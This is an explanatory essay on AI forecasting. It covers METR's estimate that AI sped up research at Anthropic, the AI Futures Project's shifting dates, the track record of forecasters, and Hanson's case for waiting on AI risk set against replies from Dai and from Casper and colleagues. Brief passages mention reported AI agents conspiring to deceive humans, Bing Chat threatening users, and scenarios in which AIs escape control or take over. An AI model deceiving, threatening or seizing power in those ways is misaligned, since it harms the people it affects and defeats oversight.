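Tom Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year, with a SAR before that. But it assumes a software-only singularity, in which better software alone keeps progress accelerating, and the economists disagree mostly about whether that can happen.

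The full AI Futures Model simulates many histories, each with different values for the unknown quantities. Lifland and colleagues kept only the histories in which AI had raised the pace of progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date for a SAR in those histories is February 2027. This is earlier than the simple taste extrapolation predicts, partly because AI in those histories typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and partly because automation keeps speeding up the research.

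The forecasters then added a second requirement, that the AI-driven speedup was only 1.2 in May. This pushes the dates later, because most histories that meet the November requirement alone are moving even faster than one that climbed from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

February 2027 deserves the least confidence of these dates. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three forecasters', gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November, so the filter keeps only histories that were very unlikely under the model. It also treats 1.7 as exact, although METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup of 1.3, which would leave about 1.24 for AI, an ordinary result. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anyone who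 still gives the model some weight should suspect that the true figure is below 1.7.

Alternatively, the model may be wrong, in which case filtering keeps the mistake. Lifland and colleagues looked into why it had been so far off but could not reach strong conclusions.

The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them rely on Anthropic's capability scores, staff polls and automation graph, or on METR's reading of Anthropic's records. If Anthropic's data is misleading in some way, most of the dates are wrong.

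### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra goes further than the AI Futures Project, but only if the acceleration compounds. In that case, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. For the acceleration to compound, better AI has to speed up researchers enough that they produce still better AI at a faster rate, even as the easy ideas run out.

The growth model shows how a mere doubling can lead to such a conclusion. When the returns to research are above the threshold, each doubling of the pace takes half as long as the one before. Suppose the feedback loop took a year to double Anthropic's pace. The next doubling would take six months, the one after that three months, and all the doublings after the first would fit into one more year. The doublings would stop long before the series was complete, but by then AI might be far beyond human researchers.

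An intelligence explosion will happen only if the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research is strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it is a little over half as strong as necessary, and METR attributes much of the early speedup to causes other than AI. If the loop is too weak and Anthropic only maintains its doubled pace, the company will make as much progress in the next year as it would have made in two years at its old pace. That would be remarkable, but far short of superintelligence. Cotra thinks it's reasonable to assume by default that automation will speed researchers up more and more, but she also says this growing speedup may only maintain the current pace of progress.

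### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the project's best-known work, *AI 2027*, that April, their single most likely year for AGI (the mode) was 2027, but their medians were somewhat later. If someone gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance and every other year less, for example, 2027 is their mode, but they may still see only an even chance of AGI by 2031. One of the team repeated the point in a forum exchange, *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, and put most of the team's modes at around 2027 or 2028.

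*Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that does the coding part of research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

In December 2025 the project replaced that model with one that put full coding automation three to five years later. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), an article in the Japanese trade press, gives the new model's representative dates as May 2031 for an Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The article attributes the delay to limits on power, data centres and chips. The AI Futures Project gave a different reason: it now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. METR's estimate has undermined that assumption.

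| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The April change came mostly from faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo and colleagues had assumed that the horizon was doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo cut this to four months and Lifland to four and a half, after METR updated its measurements and new models continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, lowering that requirement alone brings the date forward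 by about six months. The requirement is a judgement, because the time-horizon data don't establish how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs.

By August, Lifland and colleagues preferred to extrapolate coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers), because this relied less on that judgement. Their simple version assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

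Other inputs that the forecasters discuss change the date considerably. A doubling time of three and a half months, based on Anthropic's surveys and corrected for one unusually strong model, gives November 2027. If the staff's fourfold uplift is also right, the date is May 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the present uplift, 1.04, gives April 2030, but it comes from a METR study that probably missed the developers who gain most. The forecasters also tried anchoring the full model to AI companies' revenue, and were somewhat reassured that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates.

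These medians come with a great deal of uncertainty. In August, all three forecasters put at least a 10 per cent chance on an Automated Coder, which would fully automate coding, arriving by June 2027, ten months later. But Lifland also gave a 10 per cent chance that even this milestone would come after October 2070, more than forty years away, and Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave the same chance for dates after January 2050.

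### Why one group gives 2027 and another 2050

Part of the 23-year gap arises because the forecasts are about different events. A SAR has to be good at AI research, whereas the panel's AGI has to beat nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AI lagged in just one occupation, say because the work depends on long relationships with clients, the panel's date would be later but the SAR date wouldn't change.

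The AI Futures Project's TED-AI is a closer match for the panel's event. Its standard is higher, that of the top human experts, but it covers "virtually all" cognitive tasks, while the panel's event requires every occupation. The forecasters' median for TED-AI is around the start of 2028, so using it in the comparison narrows the gap by only about one year.

The gap is only a year because the AI Futures Project expects a SAR to produce TED-AI quickly. A panellist who expects shortages of compute or real-world data to slow progress could accept a SAR in 2027 and still put AGI in 2045. That panellist would disagree with the project about the speed of takeoff rather than the definition of AGI. The 2050 figure doesn't show how many panellists hold this view, because it doesn't measure when they expect a SAR.

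The panellists answered in April and May, six months before METR's report, so their forecasts don't reflect it. Between August and November, Lifland's median for a SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027, a cut of three years, or roughly three quarters of the time he had thought was left. A three-year shift would move the panel's median to 2047, while cutting its remaining time by three quarters would move it to about 2032. The panellists would probably revise their forecasts less than Lifland did, since they never relied on a model that METR's estimate contradicted.

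The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, whereas the panel's forecast allows for pauses, regulation and wars. Suppose a forecaster thinks a SAR in 2027 has a 60 per cent chance without a slowdown, and that there is a one in four chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. The unconditional probability is then 45 per cent, so the forecast changes from "likely in 2027" to "probably later". Lifland and colleagues are calling for a pause, so they hope the assumption turns out to be wrong.

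Finally, the two groups have very different members. The AI Futures Project is a handful of specialists who work on this question full time and knew that a fast explosion was possible long before most people had heard of the idea. People who find such an explosion plausible are also more likely to take up that work. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is broader, and its superforecasters earned the name by predicting mostly geopolitical events, where betting on dramatic change is usually a mistake. That caution may have made their AI forecasts worse, since Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than experts did.

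When both forecasts are for the same event, the AI Futures Project's date is about 2028, and a panel that had read METR's report might give a date anywhere from 2032 to 2047. A gap of 4 to 19 years would remain, partly because of the assumption about slowdowns. The range is wide because it depends on a guess about how the report would change the panelists' minds, but it is hard to find a reasonable guess that eliminates the gap.

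A better survey could narrow it by asking both groups a conditional question. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress would be to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers at various AI research tasks by 2027. Someone who thinks 2027 is far too early can still answer, so the question separates views about takeoff from views about timing.

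Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether Anthropic's measured progress reflects real research ability. Naam argues that forecasts such as the AI Futures Project's extend benchmark results to work that AI does much less well. He does not reach different dates by redefining milestones. OpenAI's figures give him some support. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the leading models since late 2024, while METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled.

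The comparison is rough because the baselines cover different companies and periods. A SAR also need only arrive at one company for the 2027 forecast to be right. But OpenAI's researchers also use very capable agents all day, at great expense. If AI had raised the pace of research by 70 per cent at one company, one would expect to see more of a speedup at the other.

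## How well have forecasts of AI progress held up?

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Sceptics still cite him because machines could do very little of that work in 1985. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 23 well-known forecasters whose deadlines passed unmet, all but one of whom expected things to happen too soon.

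A list of missed deadlines is bound to make forecasters look too early, because it can include someone who said "by 1985" but not someone who said "never" and so set no deadline to miss. To find out whether forecasters are usually too early, we need a sample that wasn't chosen for its failures.

### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, came closer to such a sample by using a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, which two researchers had compiled through a systematic literature search. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range and the median for a group of experts.

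Armstrong and Sotala found that expert predictions of when human-level AI would arrive varied widely, often differing by fifty years. About a third (21 of 62) put it 16 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. A forecast at that distance makes the expert's work sound relevant but can't be checked for most of a career. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joking claim that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The claim did not hold up, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

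The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala's study, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the study's spreadsheet had no column identifying experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument, so Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

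When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by profession, 54 per cent of those from people working specifically on artificial general intelligence were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent of those from other AI researchers. The data are sparse and don't show which group knew more. Those working on general intelligence may have understood the technology better, or they may have chosen the field because they were already optimistic about it.

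The predicted dates still vary widely after the correction, and Armstrong and Sotala's explanation still holds. People become good at judgements when they quickly find out whether they were right, but anyone predicting human-level AI in 1970 would have had to wait decades to find out. Many forecasters also assumed that AI would follow once computers were fast enough, without showing that no new ideas were needed. Forecasters are much better at estimating how long a known kind of work will take than at guessing when someone will have an insight.

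Today's short-range forecasts are easier to check, because a forecaster who expects automated research in 2027 can compare intermediate predictions with new data every few months. People still disagree about whether new ideas are needed. Naam thinks a runaway loop would require a conceptual breakthrough.

### Too slow on benchmarks

More recent forecasters have often made the opposite mistake. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters for predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of those 38 concerned AI benchmarks. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

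| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The same participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they don't underestimate technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon removal in 2024 was about 32 times the true figure, and the experts' was 60 times.

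The four AI misses are also better counted as one large error than as four separate ones. Language models improved much faster after 2022 than almost anyone expected, and this raised the scores on all four tests.

Across all subjects, individual participants did not beat a formula that extended the existing trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than the formula. This mildly supports forecasting AI progress by extending recent trends, although the formula did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

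People who follow AI closely have since done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which 421 people, mostly AI Digest's newsletter readers and X followers, made predictions for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
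| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were close. The worst errors were in forecasts of AI's effects outside the tests, some of which were too high and others too low. The revenue question gave respondents an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. If revenue had tripled in a year from the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion, it would have reached $19 billion, but it grew nearly fivefold.

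### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario is unusually easy to check because it contains many numerical predictions with dates. Its authors' median forecasts were already later than 2027 when they published it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says they kept that year partly because changing it would have been annoying. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, so one would expect actual progress to be somewhat slower.

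In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judged that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario was published in April 2025 and had takeoff starting 21 months later, in January 2027. At the slower pace, those 21 months would become 32, and takeoff would start in late 2027. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved the start to mid-2028.

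The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

Some of the grades also depended on the grader's choices. The length of coding tasks that AI could do was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the team's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the team had published, which contained an error. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories would have raised the overall grade from 65 to 75 per cent. The forecasters rejected that method because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute.

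Many of the scenario's descriptions held up well, including its account of AI agents that were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. However, it gave its leading company too large a lead over rivals, three to nine months, whereas the forecasters thought the real gap between the top American companies was two months at most.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75 per cent as his working figure. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress had moved closer to the scenario's pace, because the forecasters had dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were one of the scenario's worst misses. They also acknowledged a newer miss. In the scenario, China consolidates its AI projects and gives high priority to acquiring compute in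 mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this.

### Why "five months ahead" is a different kind of grade

Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. This figure and the earlier grades measure different things, so together they don't show that AI progress went from three quarters of the predicted speed to faster than predicted in three months.

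| Announced | Grade | What it compares with the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | About 65% of the pace | Progress since early 2025, averaged over benchmarks, revenue, compute and other categories |
| August 2026 | 70 to 90% of the pace | A similar average, without some of the older predictions |
| November 2026 | Five months ahead | How much AI is currently speeding up progress at one company |

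Pace is how quickly AI has moved along the scenario's path, while AI-driven acceleration is how much of the present speed is due to AI itself. Progress can therefore be behind the scenario's schedule even when AI-driven acceleration is higher than the scenario predicted for that point.

On the scenario's central trajectory, AI should succeed 80 per cent of the time at coding tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Naam and Todd's indirect estimates for the newest models were all 40 hours or less. If these are roughly right, AI is well behind the scenario on task length, even though it is ahead on acceleration.

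The November grade also requires a conversion. In the scenario, AI multiplies the speed of software research by 1.9 at the end of 2026, while the 1.7 figure applies to all progress, including gains from bigger training runs. If software supplies half of progress, a software speedup of 1.9 raises the overall pace by a factor of only 1.45. Reaching 1.7 overall would require software research to run 2.4 times as fast, so an overall speedup of 1.7 can be ahead of the scenario's software speedup of 1.9.

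At the low end of METR's range, however, AI's own contribution is only about 1.24. Under the same assumption, software research would be about 1.5 times as fast, and actual progress would be behind the scenario on this measure too.

Uplift had been one of AI 2027's weakest categories until then, partly because of how the forecasters graded it. When they wrote the scenario, they thought AI was already helping researchers noticeably. They lowered their estimate of that starting point after a METR trial found that AI tools had slowed developers down in early 2025. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

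A mistaken estimate of the starting point can distort a forecast's grade. Suppose a forecaster thinks uplift is 1.2 and predicts 1.4 a year later, but uplift was really 1.05 and rose to 1.22. It gained 0.17, or 85 per cent of the predicted 0.2, but a grader who measures from 1.2 would find a gain of only 0.02 and put the pace at 10 per cent. In a comment at Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors gave the same reason for a real score of 17 per cent, saying that the rate of growth had been much less disappointing than the score.

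### The outcome with a 4 per cent chance

When the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts in August, it said it felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, METR's report implied an AI-driven speedup that even the project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance.

One such miss proves little by itself, because someone who gives 25 unrelated events a 4 per cent chance each should expect one of them to happen. But the forecasters were looking only three months ahead, and their whole model is about how much AI speeds up AI research, the subject of this forecast.

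Lifland had adjusted his dates for unknown mistakes in the model, but only by making them later. A similar adjustment had worked before. The model behind AI 2027 gave late 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030, which by August 2026 he thought looked more accurate. Halstead also thought the new model's forecasts were too certain, and he cut the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent. Both men were right to expect surprises, but neither adjustment allowed for one that would make the dates earlier.

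In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi says he thinks many of the people who changed their predicted dates in November were belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He also worries that some have now gone too far and treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He thinks past failures of prediction matter less than what happens next. That is true when deciding what to worry about, but past failures are most of the evidence we have for judging how far to trust the next forecast.

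### From benchmark scores to dates

How well people forecast benchmark scores doesn't show how well they forecast an intelligence explosion. In the survey of 2025 predictions, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected this later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was likewise almost uncorrelated with beliefs about catastrophe by 2100.

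People can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean, as do Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose estimates of research returns underlie much of the economic debate. Erdil expects AGI to take decades, largely because he considers benchmarks a poor guide to how close it is. Naam calls the forecasters "stunningly accurate" in many of their predictions but rejects their conclusions.

To predict an intelligence explosion from benchmark scores, a forecaster also has to estimate how much a model with a given score helps researchers, and whether that help is enough to keep research accelerating. Estimates of how much models help have been poor. The AI Futures Project overestimated this uplift in early 2025 and apparently underestimated it in August 2026. Whether the help is enough to keep research accelerating is still untested, because no explosion has happened and the dates that the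 forecasting models predicted for one have not passed. Scott Alexander, who wrote the scenario with Kokotajlo and colleagues, made this point when its early predictions were coming true only weeks late. Those predictions had mostly extended benchmark trends, whereas the later ones rely on a more controversial theory of recursive self-improvement.

### Dates that move

Metaculus's median forecast for the first general AI system moved from around 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 by July 2026, a delay of more than a year during a period of rapid progress. At first sight, this gives some support to the view that an intelligence explosion is far off.

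However, a median forecast can move back simply because time passes. A forecaster might think that the chance of general AI is the same every year and that there is an even chance of it within six years. If a year passes without it, the forecaster still thinks there is an even chance within six years, so the median moves back by a year. The Metaculus median moved back about as much as this would produce, so its users seem to have treated the progress of those 19 months as roughly what they already expected. The shift is also small compared with the earlier change from 2020, when the median was decades away. The July figure also came before METR's report.

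The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median went from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario appeared, then to late 2029, and has since returned to 2027. These shifts are approximate because the milestones changed along the way. One would expect movement in both directions from someone responding to noisy evidence, whereas if his dates had always moved the same way, one could reasonably have accused him of ignoring a known bias.

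Whether the size of the latest change was justified depends mostly on the quality of METR's evidence. Suppose a forecaster in August gave a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a 15 per cent chance. If a report like METR's is ten times as likely when one is coming in 2027 as when it isn't, the chance should rise to 64 per cent. But a noisy index might produce a similar report at a company that had merely had a good year. If the report is therefore only two and a half times as likely, the chance should rise to 31 per cent. Readers who can't see the redacted evidence have reason to use a lower ratio than METR's staff would.

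Large revisions are therefore a better reason to widen a forecast than to discard it. A sceptic who ignores all forecasts still has to expect something, usually that nothing dramatic will happen soon. The superforecasters of 2022 assumed something similar about the mathematics olympiad. But Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved by about three years in three months, so it could easily move by another year or two.

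Widening a forecast's range of dates affects the two camps differently. A forecast made in November 2026 for some time in 2027 can move almost no probability to earlier dates, so nearly all the added uncertainty goes to later years, and "likely in 2027" can easily become less than an even chance. A forecast centred on 2050 can widen in both directions, since 2050 is more than twenty years away. Anyone who holds it and takes the tournament's misses seriously should put more probability on the next few years than before.

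## What is the case for waiting for clearer evidence?

If a forecast can move by three years in three months, lawmakers have some reason to wait for a better one. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, makes a fuller case for waiting. His case depends less on when powerful AI arrives than on how. He expects it to come gradually, from many companies at once.

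### Hanson's argument

Hanson starts by assuming that AI will develop like earlier broad technologies, such as energy and transport. His argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. Many competing suppliers will sell AI systems of similar ability, and those abilities will grow no faster than customers can find uses for them.
2. AIs will help or harm people mainly through the roles they take over, such as employer, soldier or supplier. Competition already limits harm in these roles, since workers can leave a bad employer and armies hold one another in check. AIs will face competition from other AIs, and people will have AI advisers.
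3. Owners notice when a system stops doing its job. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon replace it. Where a failure could hurt bystanders, liability insurance can cover their losses.
4. People have usually controlled past systems by knowing in detail how they worked, and nobody yet has that knowledge of the AIs that might do serious damage.
5. Money invested now will pay for more analysis later.

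Hanson concludes that most work on controlling AI can wait until people can see the systems in question. He accepts that an AI in charge of an army might do a lot of damage before its government could cut off supplies, but he compares this to a military coup and thinks societies' usual defences against coups are good enough. He doesn't object to small groups studying unlikely scenarios on small budgets.

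All five steps assume that AI progress won't be unusually "lumpy", Hanson's word for progress that comes in a few big jumps. He accepts that progress in narrow fields is often lumpy, but says the jumps average out across a wide field. A better battery can transform one product but barely change energy technology as a whole. "Mental tasks" is an even wider category, so an insight that put one team far ahead on all of them would be unprecedented.

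If that assumption is wrong, different steps fail depending on what happens.

| Hanson's premise | If progress is sudden | If one project gets far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Competition limits harm | Rivals may respond too late | No rival can restrain the leader |
| Owners notice faults and fix them | They may notice, but have no time for a fix | Outsiders depend on the leader to notice |
| Liability protects bystanders | Harm outruns the courts and insurers | Nobody may be able to make the leader pay |
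| Later researchers can study the real systems | They get weeks or months to do it | Only the leader's staff can do it |
| Saved money buys more analysis | There is little time left to spend it | Money may not buy access |

Sudden progress mainly undermines the idea of dealing with problems as they appear, because researchers would know more afterwards than they do today but might not be able to use the knowledge in time. A large lead, even one that grew slowly, mainly undermines the argument from competition.

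So far no company seems to have such a lead. The AI Futures Project put the gap between the top American companies at two months at most, which supports Hanson's view. But if the leader's progress became twelve times as fast, a two-month head start would amount to two years of progress at the old pace. So small gaps before an intelligence explosion don't show that the gaps would stay small during one.

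Hanson also wrote that no current system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. That claim has held up less well. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* describes a series of hacks in 2026 that showed AI agents can conspire to deceive humans. But according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), OpenAI then delayed its latest model because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. This partly supports Hanson, who expects developers to behave this way. It is less clear whether developers would notice the faults of a much more capable system, or hold it back while a rival was about to overtake them.

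### Can money make up for lost time?

Hanson is puzzled that many experts reject Yudkowsky's sudden scenario but still call AI risk urgent. The computer scientist Wei Dai had already offered an answer in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a post he drafted in 2017. It gives four reasons for urgency that apply even if an intelligence explosion happens across the whole world and no single AI takes over.

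- People's property rights may not survive once AIs are far more capable than people.
- Giving an AI the right values, and keeping them from drifting, is probably costly. If the first human-level AIs go without, safer ones may never become competitive.
- AIs' control of the economy might grow slowly by their standards but quickly by ours.
- Superintelligent AIs could probably change people's beliefs and values, through propaganda for instance, and a person without an equally capable and trustworthy AI would have little defence.

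Most of these are objections to step 2. Competition may stop AIs from exploiting one another, but people would be the weakest party in that market. Hanson answers that firms and governments are already far more intelligent than any individual, and that people don't seem much worse off for it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because firms and governments need people as workers, customers and soldiers, and would need them much less if AIs could do the work.

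The comments under Dai's post bear on step 5. One commenter who favoured waiting argued that solving a problem takes a certain amount of resources, and that it matters little whether people use them over decades or in one late push. Others replied that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and that fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast. Another commenter guessed that the output of a software project equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. If that were true of AI safety, it would take ten billion people working for one year to match what ten people could do in ten years.

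The same commenter pointed out an exception. Some problems need only one breakthrough, which a small team could make, as with public-key encryption. Suppose each independent team has a 1 per cent chance of success per year. One team working for fifty years then has about a 40 per cent chance, and so do fifty teams working for one year. Waiting would not lower the chance of success, as long as fifty good teams were available for the final year.

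Dai doubted that they would be. A researcher who stays away from the problem today doesn't add to the number of researchers available later. A funder can save money and spend it once the warning signs are clear, but by then many others will want to fund the same work, and training qualified people takes time. Interest also adds little over short periods. At 5 per cent a year, $1 million grows to $1.6 million in ten years, but only to $1.05 million in one. AI systems that can do research might relieve the shortage, which is a better argument for waiting than Hanson's investment returns, but someone would still have to know how to check their work.

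One commenter argued that companies will build in control even without outside pressure, because a completely uncontrollable AI is no use to anybody, although making an AI's values match people's is probably much harder. This seems right about faults that customers notice, but it is less reassuring about a system that does its job well only as long as doing so serves its own goals.

Anyone who favours waiting needs to know when to stop waiting. One commenter asked whether the plan was to start worrying only after seeing a superhuman AI try to take over the world. In the same exchange, Hanson said that AGI wasn't remotely close, and that a few people should track the problem and tell everyone else if they saw it coming. He added that researchers in most fields call for more money for their own field, so outsiders should discount such calls. Dai replied that Paul Christiano was spending his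 own money on alignment research, but admitted that he knew of no really good argument that AGI would come within a few decades.

On Hanson's own terms, there is more reason to work on control now than when he wrote. METR's report on Anthropic is the sort of sign Hanson's trackers would look for, though its redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge. Step 4 is also weaker, because researchers can now study models that already do part of AI research, even if these are not yet the systems that would do the damage.

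### Evidence before rules, or rules that produce evidence

Hanson writes mostly about researchers and funders. Lawmakers who want to wait usually ask for "evidence-based" policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047. He and several members of Congress objected that it addressed future risks nobody had observed. The venture capitalist Martin Casado wanted no new rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence.

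Bommasani and a slightly different group restated the position in 2025. They want evidence to inform policy, but they also want policy to help produce evidence faster. They call on governments to encourage companies to test models before release, require them to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also favour defences that would be useful whatever AI turns out to do, such as better cybersecurity. They acknowledge that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used uncertainty to delay regulation.

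The case for waiting depends largely on what counts as evidence. Bommasani's group points out that health policy relies on trials and observational data, while economic policy also accepts theory and forecasts. Nobody can run a trial of an intelligence explosion, so evidence that meets the standards of health policy would arrive during the explosion or after it. The growth model and METR's estimate already count as evidence by the standards of economic policy, though both leave a lot of room for doubt. A marginal-risk test is also hard to apply. A chatbot's help to a bomb-maker can be compared with a search engine's, but no existing technology offers a comparable baseline for automated AI research.

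The main reply to demands for strong evidence comes from Casper and colleagues, who argue that such demands can delay the collection of that evidence. AI companies hold most of the relevant information and choose what to publish. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down, because lawyers advise them that an engineer's email about a design fault may end up in front of a jury. This is a problem for Hanson's reliance on liability too, because an insurer can't price a risk that the company has avoided documenting.

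A record without accidents is also weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth launch, and Casper and colleagues say those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

They solve this by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation governs how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone the ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label supplies information.

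Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures of the second kind. These include a register of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, records of computing use, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one measure, a government AI institute.

Their argument is convincing for measures such as registration, which at worst would create some unnecessary paperwork. It is less convincing for independent assessments of every advanced system, which take time and skilled people. They reply that the leading developers have already promised to carry out the most burdensome measures on the list, but a smaller competitor may not have. They also address the worry that reporting rules would lead to stricter ones, arguing that if this happened, it would be because the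 reports had persuaded lawmakers.

Casper and colleagues criticised the 2024 article's recommendations as too vague to act on. They also objected that five of its seventeen authors had not disclosed ties to companies. The 2025 version makes much more specific proposals and lists its authors' industry ties. Several of its proposals overlap with the fifteen measures, so the two groups now disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

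### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the report. AI capabilities are growing quickly, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may expose society to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations and doesn't say which mistake is worse. According to the report, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

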